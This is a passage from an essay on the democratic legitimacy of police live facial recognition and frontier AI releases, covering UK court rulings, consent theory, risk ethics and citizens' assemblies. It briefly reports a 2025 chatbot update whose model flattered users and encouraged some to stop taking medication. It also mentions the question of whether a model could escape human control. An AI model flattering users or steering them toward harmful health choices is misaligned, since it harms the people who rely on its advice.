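Misidentification is rare but can be much more serious. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes an incident near London Bridge in February 2024, when the system matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he wouldn't give his fingerprints. He said the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid it would happen again.

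Victims of crime bear a different risk, that the police will fail to catch someone without the cameras. One of the Croydon arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. A future victim may have more at stake than Thompson did, but nobody knows who the future victims are, so they can't form a group or answer a survey. Past victims can speak about what crime does to people, though they won't all want cameras. The groups also overlap, as Thompson volunteers with an organisation that supports young people in areas affected by youth violence.

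A fair objection to weighting by risk is that it could let a few people with a lot to lose block something that would help many others. This need not happen if the weight falls short of a veto, but the weighting must count the risks of doing nothing as well as those of going ahead. This suggests that a survey should question enough residents, people from groups with higher error rates and victims of crime to report each group's answers separately, because a national average would conceal any disagreement between them.

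Different risks from a frontier model fall on different people. A risk of extinction threatens everyone alive, although the young would lose more years. Translators face a greater risk of losing work than plumbers, whichever country they live in.

AI companies might prefer to ask their customers. Customers have chosen the product, know what it is like, and can leave if they stop trusting the company. But they can accept risks only for themselves, not for people who have never used the product. When a company supplies AI for policing, its customer is the police force, not the people being policed. Users still provide good evidence of a product's benefits, which people who have never tried it may underestimate.

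### Those who know most

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that knowledgeable people should perhaps have more power than everyone else, a system called epistocracy. He compared voters to jurors. A defendant would have a serious complaint if the jurors had ignored or misunderstood the evidence, because their verdict could take away his freedom. Voters also impose important decisions on people who can't refuse them, and many voters know very little about what they are deciding. Brennan concluded that people have a right to competent government, and that democracy might violate it. His alternatives included an exam to qualify for voting, extra votes for the well informed, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them.

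David Estlund had already given one of the best-known replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He was willing to suppose that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denied that this gives them the right to rule. A doctor may know what I should eat, for example, without having the right to control my diet. Brennan answers that he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts do have one. His claim would apply to an ignorant majority as much as to an ignorant king.

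Estlund's second objection is harder to answer. Any group selected for its knowledge might also have a hidden bias that outweighs the benefit of knowing more, so reasonable people could refuse to obey it. An electorate of AI experts would be a good example, since most of the experts Pew surveyed were men, and the men were more optimistic than the women.

Brennan has suggested reducing this kind of bias by having everyone vote and take a short quiz on basic facts. Statisticians would then estimate how a public with the same mix of sex, race and income would have voted if everyone had got full marks. That might work reasonably well for a quiz about how many faces a police camera scans. A quiz on frontier AI would require people to agree first on whether a model could escape human control, which is much of what they disagree about.

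Landa and Pevnick (2019) offer a less radical possibility in the title of their paper, *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. Elections already give most decisions to a small number of representatives, who have staff and more time than the rest of us to study the issues. Unlike Brennan's council of experts, these representatives can lose their jobs if enough voters object, including voters who know little about the issues.

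### Can a majority accept an intrusion on behalf of a minority?

Majorities impose burdens on minorities all the time. People without cars can vote for a tax on petrol, and drivers have to pay it. This is usually tolerable because the tax isn't ruinous, drivers can understand the reasons for it, and they will be in the majority on something else. Abizadeh thinks democracy does rule out a permanent majority imposing laws on a permanent minority without offering reasons.

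Facial recognition could come close to that if its errors kept affecting the same people. Black respondents to the Home Office survey were more likely than others to oppose police use, and they will be outnumbered in any national vote. A majority can decide that the cameras are worth having, but it isn't entitled to give permission for a man like Thompson to be stopped. Any justification for stopping him has to be one that would still hold if the cameras were unpopular.

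Human rights law works in a similar way. Most people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, but in a case brought by a Cardiff man, the Court of Appeal held that one force had been using it unlawfully (*R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, 2020, usually known as *Bridges v South Wales Police*).

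South Wales Police had used live recognition about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom Liberty supported, said that he was in range of the cameras twice, once near a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. The police hadn't stopped him or kept his data. A lower court rejected his case entirely, but he won on three of his five grounds of appeal:

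- The interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules left police officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate, because it had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras complied with privacy rights.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which it had to do under the public sector equality duty.

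The Court of Appeal had no evidence that the software was biased. The judges thought this did not matter, because the duty exists to make public bodies look for such problems before they cause harm. They added that a body without the information it needs must get it, often by consulting "appropriate groups". English law therefore gives people at higher risk of misidentification a claim to be considered, and often a claim to be asked, however many other people support the cameras.

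Bridges lost his argument that the police's use of the cameras was disproportionate. His lawyer wanted the court to count the effect on everyone scanned, but the judges held that a negligible effect on each person doesn't become weighty because many people experience it, and said this was "not a question of simple multiplication". That is a problem for campaigners who cite the millions of faces that the police scan, and it should be one for the police too, since by the same reasoning they can't add up millions of people feeling slightly safer and set the total against a serious wrong to one man. The judges also said it might be right to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy rather than particular deployments.

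The rights in *Bridges* set conditions that the police could meet by writing better rules. London's 2024 policy permits live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch challenged the policy, and in April 2026 the High Court held that it limited officers' discretion enough. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, so we can learn little about either from the ruling. They planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

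The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that judges should have the last word on rights. Reasonable people disagree about what rights we have, and judges settle their own disagreements by voting, so he sees no good reason to prefer a majority of judges to a majority of citizens or their representatives. The obvious objection is that a majority would be judging its own case. Goodin (2011) adds in *Democratically Binding* that even an ideal democracy in which everyone could vote should limit what they could vote on, and that these limits come from the logic of democracy itself. Taking away a minority's votes would clearly break such limits, but it is less clear whether scanning its members' faces would.

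Britain compromises between these views. Judges can stop a police force from violating human rights, but they can't strike down an act of Parliament. A determined majority could therefore get much of what it wanted if it persuaded Parliament to pass a law, but an opinion poll wouldn't be enough.

### Whom do advocacy groups speak for?

Rowley says the public is on his side, and Big Brother Watch speaks for people who never agreed to have their faces scanned. The political theorist Michael Saward would call both "representative claims". In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he argued that representation involves more than politicians winning elections. People constantly claim to stand for others, and an audience may or may not accept the claim.

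Saward distinguished between the real people a claim is about and the claim's picture of them. Big Brother Watch portrays Londoners to ministers and judges as innocent people under surveillance, while Rowley portrays them as people who want criminals caught. Many real Londoners fit each picture, and some fit both. For Saward, whether such a claim is democratically legitimate depends on whether the people it is about come to accept it, given a fair chance to judge.

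In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro argues that a group can represent people who never elected it. She takes her title from a question that *The Economist* asked in 2000 about campaigners who were disrupting trade talks. The magazine apparently thought that the lack of an election settled the matter. Montanaro calls groups like Oxfam self-appointed representatives, and counts Martin Luther King as one, since he spoke for many Black Americans who had never chosen him. On her account, such a group represents people when decision-makers treat it as doing so. Whether it does so democratically depends on whether those people have some way to authorise it and hold it to account.

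Self-appointed representatives can help people whom elections serve badly, including those affected by another country's government. But Montanaro also warns that a group may serve its donors instead of the people it claims to represent, or speak for people who already have plenty of power. It is therefore worth asking who pays for a campaign and whether the people it speaks for could publicly disown it.

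Civil liberties groups have three plausible defences when most of the public disagrees with them on facial recognition. One is that they speak for the people whom the technology harms most. Big Brother Watch had a good claim to do this in Thompson's case, because he was a claimant alongside its director and had presumably agreed to the argument. It would be much harder to show that a group speaks for everyone at higher risk of misidentification. Even among the Home Office's respondents who had no trust in the police at all, fewer than half opposed police use. A group may therefore be speaking for a minority of the people it means to represent if it demands a total ban, but for most of them if it demands better safeguards.

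Campaigners may also know things that the public doesn't. Most people have never watched a facial recognition van at work, whereas Carlo has attended many deployments, and Liberty's journalists found children on watchlists. The High Court of Justice nevertheless excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, because she had acted as an advocate and was often giving opinions. She may still have been right, but when a group relies on its knowledge, other people have to be able to separate the facts from the campaign and check them. Once they have, the group's knowledge gives it no further claim to special treatment, and the police can make the same argument when they know more than the campaigners.

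The third defence, that the groups are protecting rights, is the best answer to an opinion poll. Bridges needed to show only that the police had breached his rights, not that anyone in Cardiff agreed with him, and Liberty could help him prove the breach without representing the public. But campaigners can be mistaken about rights. Bridges lost on proportionality, and Thompson and Carlo lost their whole case in the High Court. This defence entitles a group to a hearing before someone impartial, who may rule against it.

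The public still didn't authorise these groups and can't remove them. That objection would be decisive if the groups made the decisions, but usually they only try to persuade the people who do, and a minister can ignore them, as this government did when they asked for a pause. The objection becomes stronger as a group gets closer to power. Montanaro notes that the European Commission has brought such groups into policymaking without requiring them to show that they represent anyone.

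Groups that campaign against frontier AI risks are in a different position, because much of the public shares their caution. But some of them also speak for future generations, who can't disown them. AI companies that say they work for the benefit of humanity make the same kind of representative claim, also without being elected. The companies need authorisation more than the campaigners do, because they can release the model.

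## When does acceptance amount to consent?

A police force or an AI company could answer most objections to its legitimacy if everyone affected had consented. A surgeon who operates on someone who has refused is committing an assault, even if the operation goes as well as it would on a willing patient. In 1976 the philosopher A. John Simmons defined consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, according to the notes in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. Like a promise, consent is a deliberate act whose understood purpose is to change people's rights.

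Acceptance needn't involve any act. A woman can enjoy hearing her neighbour play the piano without giving him permission to come in and play hers.

### What valid consent requires

Under European data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *From Clicks to Consensus*). Medical ethics adds that the person must be capable of making the decision and able to refuse or change their mind later. Meeting these conditions would involve very different things for a face scan than for a model release.

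| Condition | Police face scan | Release of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People know about the cameras before they reach them, and roughly how often the system is wrong | People know what the model can do, and which dangers its developer is unsure about |
| Voluntariness | They have another reasonable route | They can say no without losing a job or an essential service |
| Specificity | They agree to this search with this watchlist | They agree to this model, not to AI in general |
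| Capacity | A parent or guardian decides for a young child | The same, in every country the risk could reach |
| Refusal and withdrawal | The cameras don't scan people who refuse | A refusal protects the person who refuses, and the developer can recall the model |

Some face scans easily meet these conditions. People who unlock their phones with their faces set up the feature themselves and can turn it off or use a passcode instead. A police van that scans faces can meet the information condition with good signs, but it scans whoever walks past. A model release fails the last condition for almost everyone, because a person who refuses to have anything to do with the model could still die in a pandemic it helped cause.

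The police don't claim to have each passer-by's consent to live facial recognition, and English law doesn't require it. In their High Court case, Thompson and Carlo pointed out that officers can scan people without their consent or knowledge, but accepted that the police had the power to use the technology. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), explained that the police must publish a comprehensible policy for using it, and that people must be able to foresee the policy's consequences for them. This resembles the information condition, except that nobody has to have read the policy or agreed to it. The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether the technology was a good idea.

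### Express, tacit, hypothetical and normative consent

States have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they rule millions of people who never agreed to be ruled. Philosophers have tried to justify this rule by appealing to several kinds of consent.

Express consent is the most straightforward kind. An immigrant who swears an oath to become a citizen has expressly agreed to obey the country's laws. But most people have never done anything like this, so if authority depends on express consent, governments have authority over hardly anyone.

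John Locke tried to fill the gap with tacit consent, which people give through their conduct. He thought that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws while there, even if they are "barely travelling freely on the highway". By that standard, walking down a street with police cameras would easily count as tacit consent.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, objected that staying in a country is poor evidence of consent if you can't leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to emigrate. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by remaining on board, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown. Hume also pointed out that most people think they owe allegiance because of where they were born, and it is absurd to say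 they chose something they never believed was up to them.

Simmons agreed that silence can be real consent. Suppose the chairman of a board says that the next meeting will be on Tuesday unless anyone objects, then waits, and nobody speaks. The members have consented, because they knew he was asking for their agreement and that silence would count as giving it. They also had enough time and an easy way to object, and objecting wouldn't have done them much harm. Merely living in a country doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody has asked the residents for their consent.

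Many theorists have therefore stopped basing political obligation on consent. They appeal instead to the benefits that governments provide, to people's roles as members of a community, or to the quality of a country's institutions (Simmons 2019, *Obligation, political*). Sceptics conclude that most citizens, even of decent states, have no political obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes these theories as increasingly sophisticated but no closer to agreement.

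Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I discover that it is a masterpiece. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday.

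When it is impossible to ask people for consent, whether they would have agreed can still matter. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want to live, and they should stop if they find a note in which she refused the treatment. Police who scan a crowd for a missing man with dementia can reasonably assume that he would want to be found. That assumption does not cover the other people in the crowd, because the police could ask them and some would say no. Claiming that they would agree if they were reasonable amounts to claiming that there are good reasons for the scan. There may well be, but those reasons then have to justify the scan without relying on consent.

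David Estlund's theory of normative consent, in *Democratic Authority*, is about what people ought to agree to. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger after a plane crash to follow her instructions so that they can help the injured, and he refuses. Estlund argued that the passenger's refusal to accept her authority is wrong and therefore has no effect, so he has to do as she says, just as if he had agreed.

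The main objection is that the injured people's need for help seems to explain the passenger's duty by itself, so consent adds nothing. The theory is also harder to apply to permission than to authority. A man might be wrong to refuse his dying brother a kidney, but surgeons still can't take it. A police force relying on normative consent would have to show that it is wrong to refuse a face scan and that this refusal, unlike the refusal of a kidney, doesn't count, and campaigners would dispute both claims.

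### Signs, silence and signing up

Walking past a camera sign looks most like tacit consent. Under the guidance in the College of Policing's *Where* (2022), police should put up signs early enough for people to "exercise their right not to walk into the zone of recognition". They should also announce deployments in advance, unless there is a critical threat and too little time. So people who see a sign, understand it and walk on when they could easily have taken another route have arguably agreed to the scan.

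Many passers-by won't fit that description, since they may not notice the sign or may have a train to catch. A sign that says cameras are in use also doesn't tell people that walking on counts as agreement, whereas the chairman's question made clear what would count. Refusing has sometimes had consequences too. During a trial in Romford in 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face, photographed him and, after he swore at them, fined him £90.

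Fixed cameras make tacit consent less plausible. According to Liberty's *Police use of facial recognition technology*, the police may use cameras that look like ordinary CCTV, although they should still put up signs. A shopper can avoid a van for an afternoon, but a woman who lives above a shop in Soho would have to move house to avoid a camera on the lamppost outside. Her position is like that of the man on Hume's ship, though milder. Under the guidance, some places do need more care, including hospitals, polling stations and legal advice centres, where people may have little choice about going.

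The absence of protest is weaker evidence of consent than walking past a sign about the cameras, because nobody has asked a question or set a time for objections. People may be quiet because they approve, because they haven't heard about the cameras, or because they think complaining is pointless. People can't object to a local deployment they don't know about. Among the Home Office's survey respondents who knew that police used facial recognition, only 11% had seen or heard of its use in their own area, partly because many forces weren't using live recognition.

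More than a billion people use AI products, but they have agreed to very little. AI companies could point to these users as evidence of consent, since they have at least taken some action and most could stop. However, Kyi and colleagues cite research showing that few people pay close attention to consent notices and that many become resigned to them. Some users also have an employer who expects them to use AI.

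An AI product can change after people have agreed to use it. In April 2025, OpenAI quietly updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. People who had signed up for a helpful assistant had not specifically agreed to use the updated version.

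Users can't consent for the other seven billion or so people either. Using a product also doesn't mean endorsing how its maker behaves. People who buy cars aren't agreeing that car companies should write the road safety laws, and people who use a chatbot every day can want governments to slow the development of the next one without contradicting themselves.

A favourable poll may be the best evidence of acceptance, but it has the weakest claim to count as consent. Answering a pollster doesn't authorise anyone, and respondents are mostly judging what the police may do to other people. In the Home Office survey, 57% said it was always or usually acceptable for an officer to use facial recognition on someone who refuses to give their details voluntarily. Their approval may be reasonable, since criminals would otherwise avoid identification by keeping quiet, but it isn't the consent of the person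 being scanned.

### The argument from policing by consent

The Home Office introduced its survey by saying that British policing "is rooted in the concept of policing by consent". The department said it was therefore important to understand public attitudes to facial recognition, so that its use would be appropriate and wouldn't erode confidence in the police.

The government explained the phrase "policing by consent" in *Definition of policing by consent* (2012). It refers to nine principles that people often attribute to Sir Robert Peel, the founder of the Metropolitan Police, though the first two commissioners probably wrote them. The police get their power from "the common consent of the public" rather than from the state. This consent is collective, and an individual cannot withdraw theirs from the police or from a law.

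The consent in "policing by consent" is closer to what political scientists call perceived legitimacy than to a patient's consent to treatment. The Greater London Authority describes policing by consent as the belief that effective policing needs broad public support. On that reading, the Home Office was right to commission a survey, because a police force should want to know if it is about to lose the public's cooperation.

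The survey would have to do much more to show that the public had consented to facial recognition. That argument would run as follows:

1. The police may use their powers only with the common consent of the public.
2. Most people in a representative survey find police facial recognition acceptable.
3. Therefore the police have the public's consent to use facial recognition.

The argument also needs the premise that majority approval in a survey amounts to the public's common consent to a particular technology. The Home Office didn't state or defend this premise, and the nine principles count against it. The second makes police power depend on public approval of police actions, which might seem to support using a survey, but under the fifth, the police should win public favour through impartial service and "not by pandering to public opinion". The principles describe an approval that officers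 earn over years by how they behave. A force could have that approval and still be wrong about a new camera, or could use a popular camera without having earned it.

In the Home Office's consultation document, the minister was "encouraged" by the survey and wrote that the public appeared to support police use with the necessary safeguards. The Home Office never quite drew the conclusion in step 3. Even if that support were consent, it would be conditional on the safeguards, and the government is still writing the law that would contain many of them.

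Common consent is also hard to take back. In *Why the time has come to withdraw consent to policing*, Lunt (2022), a former police officer, called on the people to withdraw their consent unless every force in England and Wales adopted a new model of policing. She could campaign for this, but the public has no procedure for doing it. People can vote for a different government or refuse to help the police with their inquiries, but neither is much like a patient telling a surgeon to stop.

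### Risks that people can't refuse one by one

A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but most risks from technology don't work like this. In a city with cars, people who hate them still breathe the fumes. If each of those people had a veto, nobody could drive, and probably nobody could build a hospital, because construction needs lorries to deliver materials. Without vetoes, some people have to live with dangers they have explicitly refused.

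The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tried to find a way between these positions in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He began with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then looked for reasons strong enough to override it. One reason is that people exchange risks. You and I put each other in similar danger when we drive, but we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. People can also exchange different risks, so I might put up with your factory while you put up with my airport. Hansson concluded that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

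His test is more demanding than the usual comparison of total benefits with total risks. A company can't pass it just by showing that a billion people will gain from a model. It must also explain why the arrangement is good for someone who won't. A farmer in Kenya doesn't have a good enough reason to bear his share of the risk if he gets nothing else, but he might if he also gets cheaper medicine and some protection against misuse.

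Police cameras may pass Hansson's test for most Londoners, who give up very little and may be slightly safer. The test is harder to pass for people the system is more likely to misidentify, because they bear more risk for the same protection. Compensation could make the exchange fairer. Holgate and Farbey record that the police agreed to pay Thompson to settle his claim about the policy in force when officers stopped him, though he had to sue first.

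The test's weakness is that someone has to judge what benefits a person. An AI company could sincerely tell the farmer that he is getting a bargain even though he never wanted to trade. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argued that medical consent is a poor model for decisions about large groups, partly because planners can't identify everyone affected or give each of them a veto. He also objected that medical consent leaves people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be able to take part early enough to change it. On this view, a company that consulted the public a week before releasing a model would be asking too late.

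Nuclear waste siting in Sweden shows that a community veto can work when the project can go elsewhere. Swedish municipalities can refuse to host a nuclear waste repository, with a narrow exception for overriding national need. The company in charge of the waste gave up on two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, after residents voted against it in the 1990s. In 2020 the council of Östhammar agreed to host the repository. Some residents still object, but the town as a whole had the power to refuse, and the two earlier refusals had made that power credible.

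Östhammar already had a nuclear power station at Forsmark, where workers in April 1986 were among the first people outside the Soviet Union to detect fallout from Chernobyl. Swedes had no say over the Chernobyl reactor, and a local veto in Ukraine wouldn't have given them one. A frontier model is more like that reactor than the repository. A town can turn away a data centre, but the developer can build it somewhere else, and the town will face much the same risk from the model.

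Research ethics starts from a stricter rule. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and allowed people to leave an experiment. Critics who call the release of powerful AI an experiment on the public appeal to this standard.

Even research ethics doesn't always require consent. Since 1996, American regulators have allowed some trials of emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand, though regulators don't treat this as the community's consent. In a trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme, people could opt out by wearing a blue bracelet.

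An AI company would struggle to qualify for this exception. Most of the people its model endangers are able to give or refuse consent, many of them won't benefit directly, and they couldn't opt out of a risk such as a pandemic. The company therefore can't claim the moral authority of informed consent by consulting some of the public. Lacking that consent doesn't prove that a release is wrong, because requiring it would also have prohibited the car.

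### Making consent collective or revocable

Kyi and colleagues propose that groups should give or refuse consent on behalf of everyone whose data would be used. A regulator or company would submit a written request, and organisers would convene a "consent assembly", modelled on a citizens' assembly and drawn from the affected population. Members would hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, and could negotiate. They could accept the use of data, reject it, or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long a company keeps the data. Separate assemblies could represent groups with particular concerns, and individuals could opt out of the collective decision.

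In one imagined case, a start-up wants to buy photographs that people uploaded to websites years ago and use them to train an image generator. It can't trace everyone in the pictures, and many of those people never had an account. A consent assembly says no, because users couldn't have foreseen this use when they agreed to share their data. The assembly's decision is also imagined, and nobody has yet tested a consent assembly.

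An assembly would do well on the information condition, because its members would know far more than someone who clicks "accept all" and a company would find it harder to trick them with a confusing button. An assembly would also give people bargaining power that they lack individually. Kyi and colleagues recommend forwarding only decisions that at least 75% of members support, which prevents a bare majority from giving away everyone's data.

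However, a decision could still go against the wishes of up to a quarter of the members and any number of people outside the assembly. If 60 out of 100 members said yes, neither side would reach the required 75%, and someone would have to choose a default outcome. For the result to count as consent, that default has to be no. Kyi and colleagues admit that collective decisions could erode individual choice, and that assemblies may not be specific enough for European law. They suggest the decisions might instead become default settings that each person could change.

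This proposal resembles consent only because people can opt out, and opting out works much better for data than for cameras. A website can exclude someone's photographs, but a live recognition camera would have to scan people's faces to find out who had opted out of being scanned. With a frontier model, opting out would keep people's data from being used but would not protect them from anything the model did. An assembly that approved a release would therefore be deciding for other people, as a parliament does, and would need similar authority.

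Consent should also be revocable. Kyi and colleagues would call a new assembly, with new members, whenever the technology or the law changed. This is realistic for facial recognition, since the police could switch off their cameras at any time.

In a proposal first published in 2025, Dai and colleagues suggest a way for people to report harm from AI systems already in use. Anyone affected by a system, including a user's family, could submit a report. An administrator would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body such as a regulator.

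The model is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. One patient's chest pain after an injection proves little, but unusually many similar reports can lead officials to investigate, as happened with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines. Dai and colleagues know of no public system that does all this for AI. ChatGPT's users drew attention to the chatbot's flattery without such a system in April 2025 because it affected so many people and made for entertaining posts. Posts about a fault that harmed only a few people in a less amusing way might not spread.

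A system for the public to report problems would give people some power to object after an AI system is released, especially if an independent body ran it and could order the company to act. If the company ran it, users could complain, but the company would decide whether to act on the complaints. Reporting also wouldn't replace permission. Patients usually agree to a vaccine before they have it, so the vaccine reporting system is an extra protection for people who have already had the chance to refuse.

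Reporting works best for harms that are frequent, noticeable and reversible. People who died in a pandemic couldn't report it. OpenAI could withdraw its update because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but a developer that lets people download a model can't get every copy back.

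## What do people say about AI after they have studied and discussed it?

Most people who answer surveys about AI have never studied it, and polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular rules, as Frazier notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026). Organisers of mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, try to address this by having a small cross-section of the population study and discuss an issue before giving their views. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such exercises worldwide.

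Few mini-publics have been about AI. Participants in those few mostly accepted AI on conditions, such as being told when they are dealing with a machine, and didn't ask for a general ban. It is hard to show that studying and discussing AI led them to this view, because hardly any organisers compared participants with a control group. Almost nobody has asked a mini-public whether companies should build more powerful AI.

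### How an assembly works

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days on AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the procedure, which was fairly typical:

1. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex, and each person received a letter with a short questionnaire about AI. Of these, 734 people replied, and 177 of them said they could attend for all four days.
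2. The organisers held a second lottery among the 177. They adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the final 40 would come close to targets for age, sex, education and political views. This is known as stratification.
3. On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard a professor explain how AI works, and talked to two members of parliament. On the second, they questioned experts, worked in small groups and voted on which issues mattered most.
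4. On the third day, they cut eight groups of issues to five, and five small groups each wrote objectives for one issue.
5. On the last day, the small groups drafted proposals and the whole assembly debated them, voting where it had to choose. Organisers edited the text on a large screen while everyone watched. Four of the five issues ended up with two proposals for society and two for politicians, and the fifth with one for society and two for politicians. That makes 19, though the EPFL AI Center gives the total as 20.

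The second lottery was used because volunteers differ from other people. Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a degree, as did 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. The lottery did less to correct the political balance. People who placed themselves well to the right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly.

A deliberative poll has a similar learning phase between its two surveys. Participants question experts who disagree with one another, but they don't have to reach a consensus themselves. Democracy Technologies credits James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with developing the method in the late 1980s.

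Members of an assembly can propose ideas that no pollster would have thought to ask about, such as the Swiss proposal for a certified label on work made by humans. Participants in a deliberative poll can't, because researchers write the proposals beforehand. But a deliberative poll, unlike an assembly's list of recommendations, can show how many people changed their minds and in which direction.

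These are the main exercises on AI:

| Exercise | People | Selection | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, UK, 2020 | 50 | Recruitment agency, with quotas | Facial recognition and other biometrics |
| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Opt-in panels | Chatbots |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Lottery | AI in the European Union |
| Stanford and Meta, 2024 | Nearly 900 in five countries | National samples | AI agents |
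| Stanford and six companies, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | National samples | AI agents |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Two-stage lottery | AI in general |
| Snohomish County, US, 2026 | 29 or 40 | Two-stage lottery | The county government's use of AI |

### What the assemblies asked for

The Swiss members wanted a good deal of regulation. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a right for authors to keep their work away from AI. In a preamble, they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and said that everyone should be free not to use it. But they also wanted wider access to AI and more money for research.

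Members also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning, according to a questionnaire that 39 of them completed. People can think better of a technology and still want it regulated. The EPFL AI Center calls the change in members' views statistically significant but doesn't mention a control group, so it is hard to say what caused it. Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or warmed to AI because they spent four pleasant days with people who work on it.

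The second assembly was in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, where residents met over three weekends in spring 2026 to advise the county on its own use of AI. Sources disagree on how many took part. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40, as does National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* for the opening weekend. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, gives 29, as does Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The final vote supports 29, at least for the last day, because one recommendation received 79%, which is 23 of 29 votes but isn't possible with 40. The organisers had planned for about 40, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*.

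The organisers paid members $500 each and provided childcare. Members heard from law professors, heads of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, including one in which someone having a heart attack dealt with an obtuse AI phone operator. They were shown a list of AI tools the county already used, including number plate cameras and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask. On seeing it, one member asked why the group was there at all.

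Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% to pass. New America reports that 35 of more than 50 passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's systems. They also wanted residents to have legal recourse if their data leaked. A recommendation that AI should be a tool for employees and not a way to replace a whole department got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

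Some members moved towards the middle. Hillary Moralez told KNKX that she had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything", but had come to see how AI could help with services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said he now thought more about its social effects. These are only two people, and reporters tend to quote those who have something interesting to say.

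The 80% rule would have produced moderate recommendations even if no members had changed their minds. If half had wanted the county to stop using AI and half had wanted it to use much more, both proposals would have failed. A rule about disclosing AI use in emails could still have passed easily, because both sides could accept it. The list of recommendations is therefore good evidence of what nearly all the members could accept, but it doesn't show what most of them would have liked best.

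### The Biometrics Council and the police

The exercise most relevant to facial recognition is older. Between February and October 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas for 60 hours of workshops (Peppin, 2021, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*). The pandemic interrupted the workshops for several months, and they finished online. Participants heard from police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners, among others.

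The institute used a market research agency instead of a lottery to recruit people, with quotas for age, ethnicity, disability, attitudes to the use of data and several other characteristics. It also held separate meetings with people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, with seven to twelve in each group, and at least one person from each group joined the main Council. A lottery for 50 places could easily have selected very few people from the groups that facial recognition is more likely to misidentify. But recruiting this way gives the agency more influence over who attends than a lottery would.

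Members wrote about 30 recommendations in small groups. Peppin presents them as a range of conclusions rather than a consensus, so we can't tell how many members agreed with each one. Some conflict. One would require 99% accuracy for police use and 95% for other uses, while another would require 100%.

In 2024–25, 99.5% of the alerts from London's live facial recognition cameras were correct. On that measure the police would meet the first standard but not the second, which probably no technology could meet. But the members didn't define accuracy, and the share of correct alerts doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras miss. The members also recommended removing all racial bias from a system before an ethics committee considered it. The retrospective system that wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones would clearly have failed that test.

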